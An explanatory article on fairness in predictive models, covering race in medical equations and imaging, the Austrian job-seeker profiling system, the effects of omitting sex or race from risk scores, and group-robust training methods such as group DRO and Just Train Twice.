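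The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. Changing the model's target to combine health with cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The repaired model still did not use race, but calculating the reduction required knowing every patient's race. This was an experiment during development, so it doesn't show what happened to patients afterwards.

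Doctors' review had done little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the share to 29.2%. In the Dutch student grant checks, by contrast, human selection made the disparity much worse.

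### Taking race out of medical equations

Some medical formulas did use race, and doctors have recently been removing it. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* traces one case to 1999, when researchers published an equation that estimates kidney function from blood tests. They included race on the grounds that Black people have more muscle on average, which affects one of the tests. The adjustment made Black patients' kidneys look healthier.

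Suppose a blood test gives an estimate of 54, and the adjustment raises it by 16% for Black patients, to about 63. An estimate below 60 is a sign of chronic kidney disease, so the same blood test would indicate disease in a White patient but not in a Black one.

A 2021 consensus statement recommended equations without race, and cardiologists have made a similar change to their risk calculators. *Race-Free Equations and Cardiovascular Risk Assessment* (Mensah, 2026) reports that researchers had done little to test the effect on heart-risk estimates in diverse populations outside North America.

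*Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* reports such a test on 21,617 adults in Amsterdam. The new equation gave lower estimates of kidney function for Ghanaian and African Surinamese participants, and classified modestly more of them as having kidney disease. Estimates of heart risk were virtually identical. This is good evidence that removing race did little harm to heart-risk estimates there. However, the participants were a general urban population aged 18 to 70, and the choice of equation could matter more for patients close to the cut-off for a transplant.

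Lung tests are a more difficult case. Doctors compare how much air a patient can breathe out with the amount they expect from a healthy person. They used to choose the expected value partly by race, but in 2023 American and European specialists endorsed a single equation for everyone. According to *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024*, this "race-neutral" equation is a weighted average of the old race-specific ones. Its developers therefore relied on race labels, although doctors can use the equation without them.

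Replacing separate equations for two groups with their average makes lung function look worse in one group and better in the other. If, for example, healthy people breathe out 4.0 litres in group A and 3.4 in group B, the average equation predicts 3.7 for everyone. A member of group B who breathes out 3.3 litres falls from 97% of the predicted value to 89%, and a doctor is more likely to look for disease. A member of group A with the same result rises from 83% to 89%, and a doctor is more likely to miss something.

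Whether this is an improvement depends on why the healthy averages differ. If pollution or poverty has damaged lungs in group B, the old equation treated the damage as normal. But if the difference is harmless, the new equation will lead to unnecessary tests for some healthy people.

*Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* reports estimates that the change helps doctors recognise lung disease earlier in Black patients, but also warnings that removing a strong predictor could worsen disparities. Specialists seem to have accepted the change. In the US survey *Current Practices and Preferences Regarding Race and Spirometry Interpretation*, only 9% of respondents recommended race-specific equations, although most respondents were academics.

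### X-rays that reveal race

Radiologists generally believe they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues showed in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022) that ordinary image models can. The researchers used chest X-rays of about 209,000 patients from three collections and treated the patients' self-reported race as the correct answer.

They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen Black patient a higher score for being Black than a randomly chosen patient of another race. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The models scored about 0.98 on patients from the collection used for training, and between 0.96 and 0.98 on the other two collections. Models for other types of image scored 0.81 on mammograms and up to 0.96 on chest CT scans.

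The researchers could not find out how the models recognised race. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. Covering parts of the image did not remove the signal, and a ninth of the image was usually enough. Some models still recognised race in images so heavily filtered that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell they were X-rays.

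Disease might explain more of the models' success than these tests suggest, because the AUC fell to 0.75 when the researchers trained a model on data with an equal distribution of diseases. Part of that drop could come from having fewer training images, since balancing a dataset usually means discarding some. The models also recognised race in X-rays with no sign of disease, so disease is unlikely to explain most of their success.

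The researchers trained all these models to predict race. A hospital would want to know whether a model trained to find disease learns race anyway. Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Reading Race*, an earlier version of the same study. They froze a disease-detection model and trained only a new final layer to predict race from the features the model had already learned. The new layer reached an AUC of 0.86, so those features contained a good deal of information about race.

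Gichoya and colleagues conclude that making an imaging model "colorblind" may be impossible. They recommend auditing models by race, sex and age, and including self-reported race in image datasets whenever possible.

Later work supports a milder version of their conclusion. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that models could predict age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, but predicted race much less accurately and did not transfer well to other institutions. *Drop the shortcuts* reports that training on altered copies of medical images made race harder to detect and improved fairness, so developers may be able to weaken the signal even if they can't remove it.

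Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) showed in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can learn a patient's race or ethnicity from vital signs alone, so these measurements, like medical images, can act as proxies.

### Do models that contain more demographic information treat patients less fairly?

A model's features can contain information about race without that information affecting its diagnoses. Gichoya and colleagues wrote that models "appear to make use of this capability", but they had not tested this.

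Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, looked for a connection between how easily a sensitive attribute could be predicted from a model's features and how much more often the model missed disease in one group than in another. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, varying the diagnosis, the attribute, the training method and the settings, and measured both quantities for each model.

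The two measures tended to rise together. The correlation was 0.82 for age in models that classified X-rays as free of disease or not, and 0.71 for race in models that detected fluid around the lungs. Gaps between age groups reached 30 percentage points. These correlations make it more plausible that the models missed disease because they relied on age or race, but they do not prove it.

Some training methods reduce the demographic information in a model. In one, a second network predicts the patient's group from the first network's features, and training penalises the first network when the prediction is correct. When the researchers tested the models on other patients from the same Boston dataset, several methods nearly closed the gaps with little loss of overall accuracy. But the fairer models often had less reliable risk scores for some groups.

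The improvement did not always carry over to other hospitals. In five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute that Yang and colleagues examined, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In a separate example, a model trained on Stanford X-rays treated women and men almost equally there, but on the Boston X-rays, the share of sick patients it called healthy rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men.

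A hospital that buys a model usually can't see how it performs on its own patients until after installation. The researchers compared eight ways for a developer to choose a model using only the original data, and tested the choices in 42 settings at other hospitals. Choosing the model with the least demographic information in its features led to smaller gaps, on average, than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. Training with the second network also did better than ordinary training.

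This is some of the best evidence for limiting the information a model has about patients, but it is much stronger for age and sex than for race. Only the Boston and Stanford datasets recorded race, and just 8 of the 42 settings included it, all at Stanford.

A developer also needs demographic labels to follow the advice. The second network can't learn to guess a patient's group without labeled examples, and nobody can measure how much a model's features reveal about race without knowing the patients' race. A hospital that deleted those labels to make its model race-blind couldn't use these methods to make it less sensitive to race.

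Yang and colleagues add that removing demographic information is not always desirable. Sex directly affects the risk of breast cancer, for example, so a model that ignored it would be worse.

Newer, more general models still have this problem. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, published in 2025, compares a leading chest X-ray model with qualified radiologists. The model missed disease more often in women, younger people and Black patients, and these gaps were larger than the radiologists'. The model's features also revealed much more about patients' race than the radiologists could tell from the images.

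### A failure that no demographic label names

Race, sex and age labels reveal only failures that follow race, sex or age. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes another kind, which it calls hidden stratification. A diagnosis such as "lung cancer" covers several types of tumour that look different on a scan. If they all share one label in the data, a model can fail on one type while its average performance stays high.

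Their clearest example is a model that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube, called a chest drain, to let the air out. In the test images, 80% of the collapsed lungs already had a drain. The model's overall AUC was 0.87, but it was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without one.

The model had apparently learned to detect the tube used to treat a collapsed lung. Patients who already have the tube are usually out of danger, but an untreated collapsed lung can kill, so the model was worst at finding the patients who most needed treatment.

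An audit by race could easily miss this. If drains were equally common among Black and White patients, the model would do about equally well for both groups, so the audit would find no disparity even though untreated patients of both races would still be at risk.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding such subgroups:

- An expert can list the important subtypes in advance and label them in the test data. A radiologist did this for hip fractures and found that a model with a miss rate of 1.9% overall missed 10% of subtle fractures. This only works for subtypes the expert thinks of.
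- An expert can look through the model's mistakes for a pattern. This is how a radiologist noticed the drains, but a rare subtype may produce too few mistakes for anyone to see one.
- A program can group similar images and compare error rates. In the collapsed-lung data, 84% of the images in the low-error cluster had drains, compared with 17% in the high-error cluster. The same method found nothing useful in a set of bone and joint X-rays.

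The third method is related to the clustering of Dutch students described earlier, and someone still has to work out what the clusters have in common.

Researchers are still working on how to find the subgroups a model fails on when patient information is missing. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) proposes one method and notes that important failures do not always match the fields developers have on file. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) identifies a weakness in clustering images by a model's features. During training, a model learns to ignore details that seem irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as differences in how a scanner produced the image. If one of those details causes the errors, the clusters may not separate the affected images from the rest.

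### What makers of medical AI report

Buyers of medical AI often can't check for even simple disparities, because manufacturers publish so little. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2025 review of devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), found no published information on the demographics of test patients for 95.5% of the devices and no published assessment of bias for 91.3%.

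The figures for recent devices look better. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reviewed 168 devices authorised in 2024 and found that 43.5% of the public summaries reported patients' sex and 15.5% reported race or ethnicity. The two reviews may have counted differently, so the comparison is only a rough sign of progress. Both relied on public documents, and companies may have given the FDA more information than was published.

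A summary can also list how many women were in a test without giving the results for women. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* looked at studies of radiology products. Of the 453 that were not limited to one sex, 366 recorded patients' sex, but only 59 of those reported performance by sex. In the other 307, the researchers presumably had the evaluation label but either did not make the comparison or did not publish it. More recent studies were not significantly more likely to report results by group.

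*Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found no product approved in Japan with published results by age, sex or ethnicity. Three products had published results by make of scanner. One detected 65% of lung nodules on scans from one company's machines and 69% on scans from another's, a difference that a demographic audit would not be designed to find.

A first check does not require collecting many labels. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that used chest X-rays from 512 Black and 512 White patients, 3% of the available data, to decide which group the developers should collect more images from. For a disease that affects 5% of patients, however, a sample of this size would include only about 26 cases per group, too few to measure miss rates precisely.

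## Job training and hiring: when leaving an attribute out helps and when it hurts

Taking race out of the lung equations made one group look sicker and another healthier. Something similar happens when a job agency takes sex out of its predictions. A man and a woman with the same record then get the same score, usually somewhere between their two previous scores. Women gain from this in datasets where sex counted against them and lose in datasets where it counted in their favor.

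### An Austrian algorithm that marked women down

In October 2018 Austria's public employment service, the AMS, announced a system for sorting job seekers by their chances of finding work. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* describes its three groups:

- Group A had a better than 66% chance of working for at least three of the next seven months. The AMS expected these people to manage without much help.
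- Group C had less than a 25% chance of working for at least six of the next 24 months. The AMS planned to spend less on them and have an outside organisation look after them.
- Group B was everyone else. It would get most of the training, because the AMS believed that expensive courses did little for the other two groups.

The agency published a logistic regression to illustrate the system. This kind of model adds up points for each characteristic and converts the total, z, into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z). Being a woman lowered the total by 0.14. Caring for relatives also lowered it, but only for women. The president of the AMS said that caring duties had hardly any effect on men's prospects in the data. The agency said its system captured the "harsh reality" of the labour market.

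A penalty of 0.14 is fairly small. If a man has a 68% chance, a woman with the same record has 65%. Here the penalty would help her by moving her from group A into group B. At the other end of the scale, a similar penalty could move a woman from group B into group C. Höltgen and Oliver cite figures from the system's documentation showing that 5% of women and 3% of men landed in group C. Members of group C lost the expensive specialised training but kept access to 90–95% of support measures, according to court documents reported by PPC Land.

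### Why a well-fitted model can widen a gap

Höltgen and Oliver show that realistic predictions do more than reflect an existing gap once somebody uses them to make decisions, contrary to what the agency's defence assumes.

They compare disparate impact with the difference in base rates. Disparate impact here is the gap in selection rates between groups A and B. The difference in base rates is the share of group A that has the good outcome in the data minus the same share for group B. A model is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the people to whom it gives a 70% chance have the outcome. If it is calibrated within each group, the gap between its average predictions for the two groups equals the difference in base rates. But selection rates depend on the share of each group above the cut-off, which the averages don't determine.

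Their example has four equally common types of people and three predictors. They don't assign the types to groups, but suppose the types are women with a diploma, women without one, men with a diploma, and men without one.

| | Woman, no diploma | Woman, diploma | Man, no diploma | Man, diploma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True chance | 40% | 40% | 55% | 70% |
| Predictor 1 | 45% | 45% | 45% | 70% |
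| Predictor 2 | 47.5% | 55% | 47.5% | 55% |
| Predictor 3 | 51.25% | 51.25% | 51.25% | 51.25% |

All three predictors are calibrated for the population as a whole, because each gives the types it groups together their average chance. With a cut-off of 50%, predictor 1 selects only men with diplomas, predictor 2 selects everyone with a diploma, and predictor 3 selects everyone. Someone who knew the true chances would select all the men and none of the women, a disparate impact of 100 points, even though the base rates differ by only 22.5 points.

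A model given diplomas but not sex would arrive at Predictor 2. This predictor closes the gap completely, but its decisions are right about 54% of the time, compared with 61% for decisions based on the true chances.

The loss of accuracy can be much smaller when many people are close to the cut-off. Selecting someone with a 52% chance is right 52% of the time and rejecting them is right 48% of the time, so rejecting them lowers expected accuracy for that person by 4 points. If a tenth of the population is in this position, reversing all of those decisions lowers overall accuracy by 0.4 points. If they all belong to a group that makes up half the population, it also changes disparate impact by 20 points. Many models can be about equally accurate and still treat people very differently, which researchers call model multiplicity.

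Logistic regression is particularly weak here because it gives every member of a group the same bonus or penalty in log-odds. A bonus of 0.75 raises a 90% chance to 95%, but it raises a 50% chance to 68%. Fitting the model sets the bonus to match the groups' overall averages, yet the bonus changes predictions most in the middle of the scale, where the cut-off often is. With a cut-off of 50%, anyone without the bonus whose prediction is between 32% and 50% is rejected, while someone with the same record and the bonus is accepted.

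### How much omission changed in real data

Höltgen and Oliver illustrated this with New York census data, using two simple models to predict who earned at least $50,000. In the model that used education and sex, men needed an associate's degree to count as likely high earners and women needed a master's. That model put 47.7% of men and 21.2% of women in that category. The model that used education alone put 38.9% of men and 44.9% of women in it. Accuracy was almost the same, at 70.0% with sex included and 69.9% without it.

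The gap shrank from 26.5 points to 6 but reversed. The second model predicts high earnings for a larger share of women than men, because more of the women had advanced degrees. In the full census dataset, however, men were 15 points more likely to earn that much. An agency might still prefer this error to the first model's double standard.

They then ran fuller tests on two US census datasets of 1.4 to 3.2 million people each, and on records of 69,372 Swiss job seekers. They tried logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. Leaving out sex, race or citizenship never reduced accuracy by more than 1%, and it reduced disparate impact by 15% to 80% (around 20% for race). These reductions are relative, so even a large one might not affect many people in the census data on employment, where the base rates for men and women differed by only 6 points.

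They also used the Swiss records to imitate the Austrian system. They predicted each person's chance of working for at least six of the next 24 months and put everyone whose chance was below 25% in group C.

| Model | Men in group C | Women in group C | Gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with gender | 1.6% | 2.2% | 0.7 points | 0.680 |
| Logistic regression without gender | 1.7% | 2.0% | 0.2 points | 0.680 |
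| Boosted trees with gender | 3.9% | 8.3% | 4.4 points | 0.700 |
| Boosted trees without gender | 4.5% | 6.1% | 1.6 points | 0.697 |

The gaps don't quite match the other columns because of rounding. With boosted trees, leaving out gender would keep 22 more women in every thousand eligible for training and exclude 6 more men in every thousand, with almost no loss in how well the model ranks people. With logistic regression, the change is tiny.

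This is good evidence that an agency shouldn't include gender by default for the sake of more realistic predictions. It is weaker evidence that the resulting policy would be better, because a person's chance of finding work is different from how much a course would improve that chance. *Assessing Disparate Impacts of Personalized Interventions* (2019) examines the benefit of training using a French trial that randomly assigned job seekers to it. In the comparison of about 7,950 people, older job seekers who would have benefited from training were up to 10 points less likely to be chosen for it than younger ones who would have benefited. The paper warns that large disparities can remain after a developer removes sensitive attributes from the decision rule.

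### When a good score means less help

*Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues, 2025) tested the Austrian model on data from 678 job seekers under 25 in Vienna. The version for young adults gave women a bonus instead of a penalty. In the test data, women were 9 percentage points more likely than men to find work within the period. The Austrian model was 19 points more likely to rate women than men as having high chances, and a logistic regression the researchers trained was 30 points more likely to do so.

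Both models exaggerated the gap, as Höltgen and Oliver would predict. But here overly high scores did the harm, because people rated as having a high chance of finding work get less support. Among those who failed to find work, the share the Austrian model wrongly rated as high-chance was 19 percentage points higher for women than for men. The exact figures are uncertain because the test set had about 200 people, and the model's reported error rates imply that it rated only about 20 of them as high-chance.

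Achterhold and colleagues tried setting a different cut-off for each gender, which shrank the 19-point gap in ratings to 2 points and reduced accuracy from 67% to 64%. Using these cut-offs requires knowing each job seeker's gender when the decision is made. The study did not test leaving gender out.

### A hiring simulation in which omission hurt women

The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, published a simulation with the opposite result. In *Ignorance isn't bliss*, Reid and O'Callaghan created a set of fictional job applicants, about two-thirds of them men, and trained a model to predict which ones the company had hired. The model's only inputs were gender and experience. It was 77% accurate, and 27% of the people it selected were women.

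Without gender, accuracy fell to 74% and the share of women among those selected fell to 17%. A female applicant's chance of selection dropped from about 72% of a male applicant's to about 40%.

The simulated women had less experience than the men, but many were just as suitable. The original model had learned to correct for this by subtracting points for being male. Suppose a woman with four years' experience is as likely to be suitable as a man with six. A model that uses gender can rate them equally, but one that uses only experience gives her the same rating as a man with four years, who is a weaker candidate. If the cut-off is five years, she is rejected.

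Reid and O'Callaghan chose the numbers in their simulation, so it shows that this can happen, but not how often. They acknowledge that removing an attribute sometimes makes outcomes more equal. But the pattern they simulated is plausible wherever career breaks leave capable women with shorter CVs.

### Risk scores that overstate women's risk

The best real-world evidence that leaving an attribute out can hurt comes from criminal justice, where women reoffend less than men with similar records. Palo Alto University's *Gender Equality is an Inequality in Risk Assessment* summarises a 2016 study by Skeem, Monahan and Lowenkamp of 14,310 federal offenders whom probation officers had scored with a tool that leaves out gender. Among people with a "moderate" score, 37% of the women and 52% of the men reoffended. Men were 1.53 times as likely as women with the same score to be arrested again, and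 2.27 times as likely to be arrested for a violent crime.

If four-fifths of the people in the moderate band are men, the band's combined rate is 49%. An officer who applies that figure to everyone overstates a woman's risk by 12 points and understates a man's by 3. The error is larger for women because they are the smaller group and count for less in the average. In the federal system, these scores guide supervision and services after conviction, not sentences, so the immediate harm is probably unnecessary supervision.

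COMPAS, a commercial tool for scoring defendants, has a similar problem. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) calculates that 51% of the women COMPAS rated high risk faced a new charge within two years, compared with 64% of the men. Women received scores 1 to 2 points higher than men who were equally likely to reoffend. Research Outreach describes a study of 6,172 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, that also found COMPAS overstated women's risk. The county used general scales even though a version designed for women was available.

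Not every tool has this fault. In *Where's the bias*, DeMichele, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024) tested the Public Safety Assessment, which judges use before trial, in Kentucky and found no evidence of bias by sex. If a tool's other questions already capture why women reoffend less, leaving out sex does little harm.

### What decides the direction

Women in the New York data were less likely to have high incomes than men with the same education, so ignoring sex raised their predictions. In the hiring simulation, women were more likely to be hired than men with the same experience, so ignoring sex lowered their predictions. Men had the higher base rate in both cases, but the effects were opposite because they depend on the difference between the sexes that remains among people who are alike on the other inputs. With logistic regression, a developer can usually tell the direction of that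 difference from the sign of the attribute's coefficient.

Leaving out protected attributes can remove more or less of that difference, depending on the proxies left in the data. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (2021), a German study that shares its main title with the Austrian one, found that variables correlated with the protected attributes still introduced group differences when the attributes themselves were left out of training.

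Recorded outcomes may not reflect who was suitable for the job. If employers turned down suitable women, a model with access to sex learns to rate women lower and still looks accurate when tested against those records. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that biased labels damaged fairness considerably more than having few examples of a group.

*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) gives a rule for such cases. An attribute should be left out if, among people who are alike on all the other inputs, it is correlated with the recorded outcome in one direction and with the true outcome in the opposite direction.

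Their example is the use of geography to predict crime. Suppose police make an arrest for half of all offences in one neighbourhood and a quarter in another. If one person from each neighbourhood has two past arrests, the first has probably committed about four offences and the second about eight. Past behaviour is only a rough guide, so suppose they go on to commit five and six more, leading to an expected 2.5 and 1.5 arrests. A model trained on arrests would use the neighbourhood to rank the first person as more dangerous, even though the second commits more offences. Without the neighbourhood, it would rank them equally, which is closer to the truth.

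The rule is hard to apply because nobody has a complete record of true offences, which also leaves some doubt about the scores for women. If police are less willing to arrest women, the true gap in reoffending is smaller than the gap in arrests. But policing of men and women would have to differ enormously to explain all of the 2.27-fold gap in violent crime.

### Using the attribute only in training

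Lipton and colleagues used 2,000 simulated job applicants to show what can go wrong when a method uses gender to equalise outcomes in training but withholds it from the finished model. The employer had hired purely on experience, which averaged 11 years for men and 5 for women. The data also included hair length, which had played no part in hiring.

A model trained to equalise men's and women's hiring rates without seeing applicants' sex favoured those with long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years' experience and accepted long-haired men with less. The hiring rates were nearly equal, but some of the best-qualified women lost jobs they would have got under the old system.

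They found a milder version of this in about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had been admitted at almost the same rate, so the researchers created discrimination by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. They trained an ordinary model on the altered data, then one with the equalising method. The method turned 43 admissions into rejections, including those of 5 women whose other details the model associated with men.

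The ordinary model admitted women at 71.4% of the men's rate, and the equalising method could raise this only to 77.6%. Separate cut-offs for each sex raised it to 78.3% with the same accuracy, and to almost 100% while losing less than one further point of accuracy. Lipton and colleagues prove that if the true probabilities are known, separate cut-offs are the most accurate way to reach a given balance between groups. They also keep the best-qualified women ahead of other women. But an employer that openly holds men and women to different standards may be breaking discrimination law.

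### Comparing the two models requires the attribute

Höltgen and Oliver advise developers to try models with and without the attribute where they can. They needed to know people's sex to discover that leaving it out had narrowed the gap. Skeem and colleagues also needed this information to discover that leaving out sex had distorted the scores.

Removing a column is also a haphazard way to choose among equally accurate models. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) develops ways to sample such models and pick the fairest, which again requires comparing groups. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) notes that adding group membership to a model can typically correct miscalibrated risk scores, but may be illegal or politically unacceptable. It recommends checking calibration by group whether or not the model uses the attribute.

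This comparison is no longer possible for the original Austrian system. The data protection authority banned the system in August 2020, before its national launch, and the ban also covered storing the data. On 1 September 2025 a court ruled that the system had been lawful because advisers made the final decisions, and Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) interprets the judgment as supporting its continued use. But according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, the AMS deleted everything connected with the project in the autumn of 2020 and has no plans to revive it.

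## Image and text benchmarks: repairing a model without group labels

A developer needs a record of people's sex to choose between a model that uses sex and one that ignores it, but repairing a model might require less information. Suppose complaints have convinced a developer that a model is failing some group, but nobody has recorded who belongs to it. Several training methods are designed to help the group anyway. Researchers have tested many of them on a few public datasets that include group labels, which they can hide during training.

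The methods often work well on these benchmarks, but most still need some group labels, in a place that is easy to overlook.

### A bird classifier misled by the background

The standard test is Waterbirds, a dataset in which a model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by combining photographs of birds with separate photographs of scenery. Most of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds against water and landbirds against land.

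| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A model that classified birds by background alone would be right on about 95% of these images and wrong on every waterbird on land. Researchers treat each cell of the table as a group and report worst-group accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. The background-only model would have a worst-group accuracy of 0%.

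The background in the bird images stands in for a sensitive attribute. CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, is closer to a real case because the attribute is gender. The model has to recognise blond hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men, so it tends to treat being a woman as a sign of being blond. Two text datasets have the same structure. In MultiNLI, words such as "never" cause errors when a model classifies whether two sentences contradict each other. In CivilComments, mentions of groups such as Muslims or women cause errors when a model classifies comments as toxic.

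### Minimising the largest group loss

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. Worst-group training calculates the average loss separately for each group and minimises the largest of these averages:

ordinary training: minimise (sum of all losses) / n

worst-group training: minimise max(L₁, L₂, …, Lₘ)

Here n is the number of examples and L₁ to Lₘ are the average losses of the m groups. Suppose model A has a loss of 0.1 on a group that makes up 95% of the data and 2.0 on the rest, while model B has losses of 0.25 and 0.4. The overall averages are about 0.20 for A and 0.26 for B, so A is better under the ordinary training objective, but B is better under the worst-group objective because its highest group loss is 0.4, compared with 2.0 for A.

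Sagawa and colleagues did this with group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which needs a group label for every training example but not for the people or pictures the finished model classifies. At first it barely worked, because a large neural network can memorise its training data, which brings the loss close to zero for every group and leaves no worst group to improve. On CelebA, group DRO and ordinary training both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%.

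Preventing the network from fitting the training data perfectly, for example by stopping early, solved this. Group DRO then reached 88.3% on CelebA. Ordinary training fell to 25.0% when stopped early, because its accuracy dropped first on the blond men.

### Guessing which examples need help

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues had already tried to do without group labels in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018). They were thinking of online services, where people tend to leave if a model serves them badly, so the next version has even less data about them. Their method assumes only a minimum size for the smallest group, and protects against the worst case for any group at least that large. In practice, it picks a cut-off, η, ignores every example whose loss is below it, and minimises the average of (loss − η)² over the data. If η is 1, an example with a loss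 of 3 contributes 4, one with a loss of 1.2 contributes 0.04, and one with a loss of 0.5 contributes nothing.

They tested this on software that suggests the next word of a tweet, using tweets in African-American and standard American English and ratings from 1,000 online workers. In simulations based on the ratings, median satisfaction among the minority rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would keep using the software rose from 70% to 85%. The majority was slightly less satisfied.

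Giving more weight to high-loss examples can make a model focus on outliers. To address this, *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues, 2020) adds a second model, the adversary. It receives each example's inputs and correct answer, but not its group, and learns which kinds of example the main model gets wrong. Those examples then count for more in the main model's training, which alternates with the adversary's. The adversary is a linear model, so it can only pick out errors that follow a broad pattern.

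Lahoti and colleagues measured the AUC for the worst-off group by race and sex. It rose from 0.867 to 0.881 on income data and from 0.790 to 0.798 on law school admissions, but fell from 0.674 to 0.658 on the COMPAS data about reoffending. They suggest COMPAS may differ because its outcome labels are unreliable and its other variables predict race poorly. A linear model could predict race with 90% accuracy in the income data and 94% in the law school data, but only 61% in COMPAS. These figures are only a rough guide, because accuracy can be high simply when most people belong to one race. The method depends on proxies, so it should work best where the other variables still reveal the most about the withheld attribute.

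### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed something simpler:

1. Train an ordinary model, but stop early, before it can memorise the rare cases.
2. Run it on its own training data and collect every example it gets wrong.
3. Make a new training set in which each of those errors appears many times, say 50, and every other example appears once.
4. Train a new model on this set in the ordinary way.

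Ideally, the early model has learned the misleading shortcut, so its mistakes are mostly examples where the shortcut fails. On Waterbirds this was partly true. Based on the published rates, the early model misclassified roughly 257 training images. These included about 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land and 69 of the 184 landbirds on water, but more than half were waterbirds on water, where the background should have helped. Liu and colleagues think this happened because waterbirds of any kind are rare in the data.

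Worst-group accuracy dropped by 6 points without those extra errors. When the researchers replaced each error with a random image from the same group, accuracy barely changed. The list of errors therefore seems to work as a crude set of group labels, and it doesn't much matter which images from each group are on it.

The table gives worst-group accuracy from the same paper. Neither Hashimoto and colleagues nor Lahoti and colleagues used these datasets, but CVaR DRO, which minimises the average loss over the worst-predicted fraction of examples, is closely related to the 2018 method. Learning from Failure trains a deliberately biased model alongside the main one and gives more weight to the examples the biased model finds hard. The last column shows the share of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO that each method closed, averaged over the four datasets.

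| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% | 0% |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 64.4% | 68.0% | 60.5% | 21% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% | 34% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% | 75% |
| Group DRO (all training labels) | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% | 100% |

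Just Train Twice closed 48% of the gap on MultiNLI and 95% on CivilComments. The CivilComments result is less impressive because simply balancing toxic and non-toxic comments does about as well as group DRO there. The repair also lowered average accuracy on CelebA from 95.6% to 88.0%, compared with 92.9% for group DRO.

### The labels used to choose the settings

The method requires choosing when to stop the early model and how many times to repeat its errors. Liu and colleagues tried many combinations and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which is data held back from training for tuning. Measuring worst-group accuracy requires group labels, and the validation images had them (1,199 images for Waterbirds and 19,867 for CelebA). They tuned every method in the table this way, including ordinary training.

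When they chose the settings by average accuracy, which needs no group labels, the worst-group accuracy of Just Train Twice fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Sagawa and colleagues got 60.0% and 41.1% from ordinary training with standard settings. The experiments differed in other ways, but on these figures Just Train Twice without any group labels had little or no advantage over ordinary training.

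Just Train Twice can work with far fewer labels than group DRO, though. On Waterbirds, it still reached 86.9% with 119 labelled validation images, but fell to 76.0% with about 60. On CelebA, 993 were enough.

I would be careful with the figure of 119.

A random tenth of the Waterbirds validation set contains about 13 waterbirds on land, so one image changes that group's accuracy by nearly 8 points, and chance heavily influences which settings score best. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes this problem on a version of CelebA, where a validation set with very few minority examples led the researchers to pick a model when a better one was available.

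The Waterbirds validation set is also unusually helpful. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) points out that each kind of bird is split evenly between land and water backgrounds. If the validation images had the same mix as the training images, a sample of 119 would include one or two waterbirds on land.

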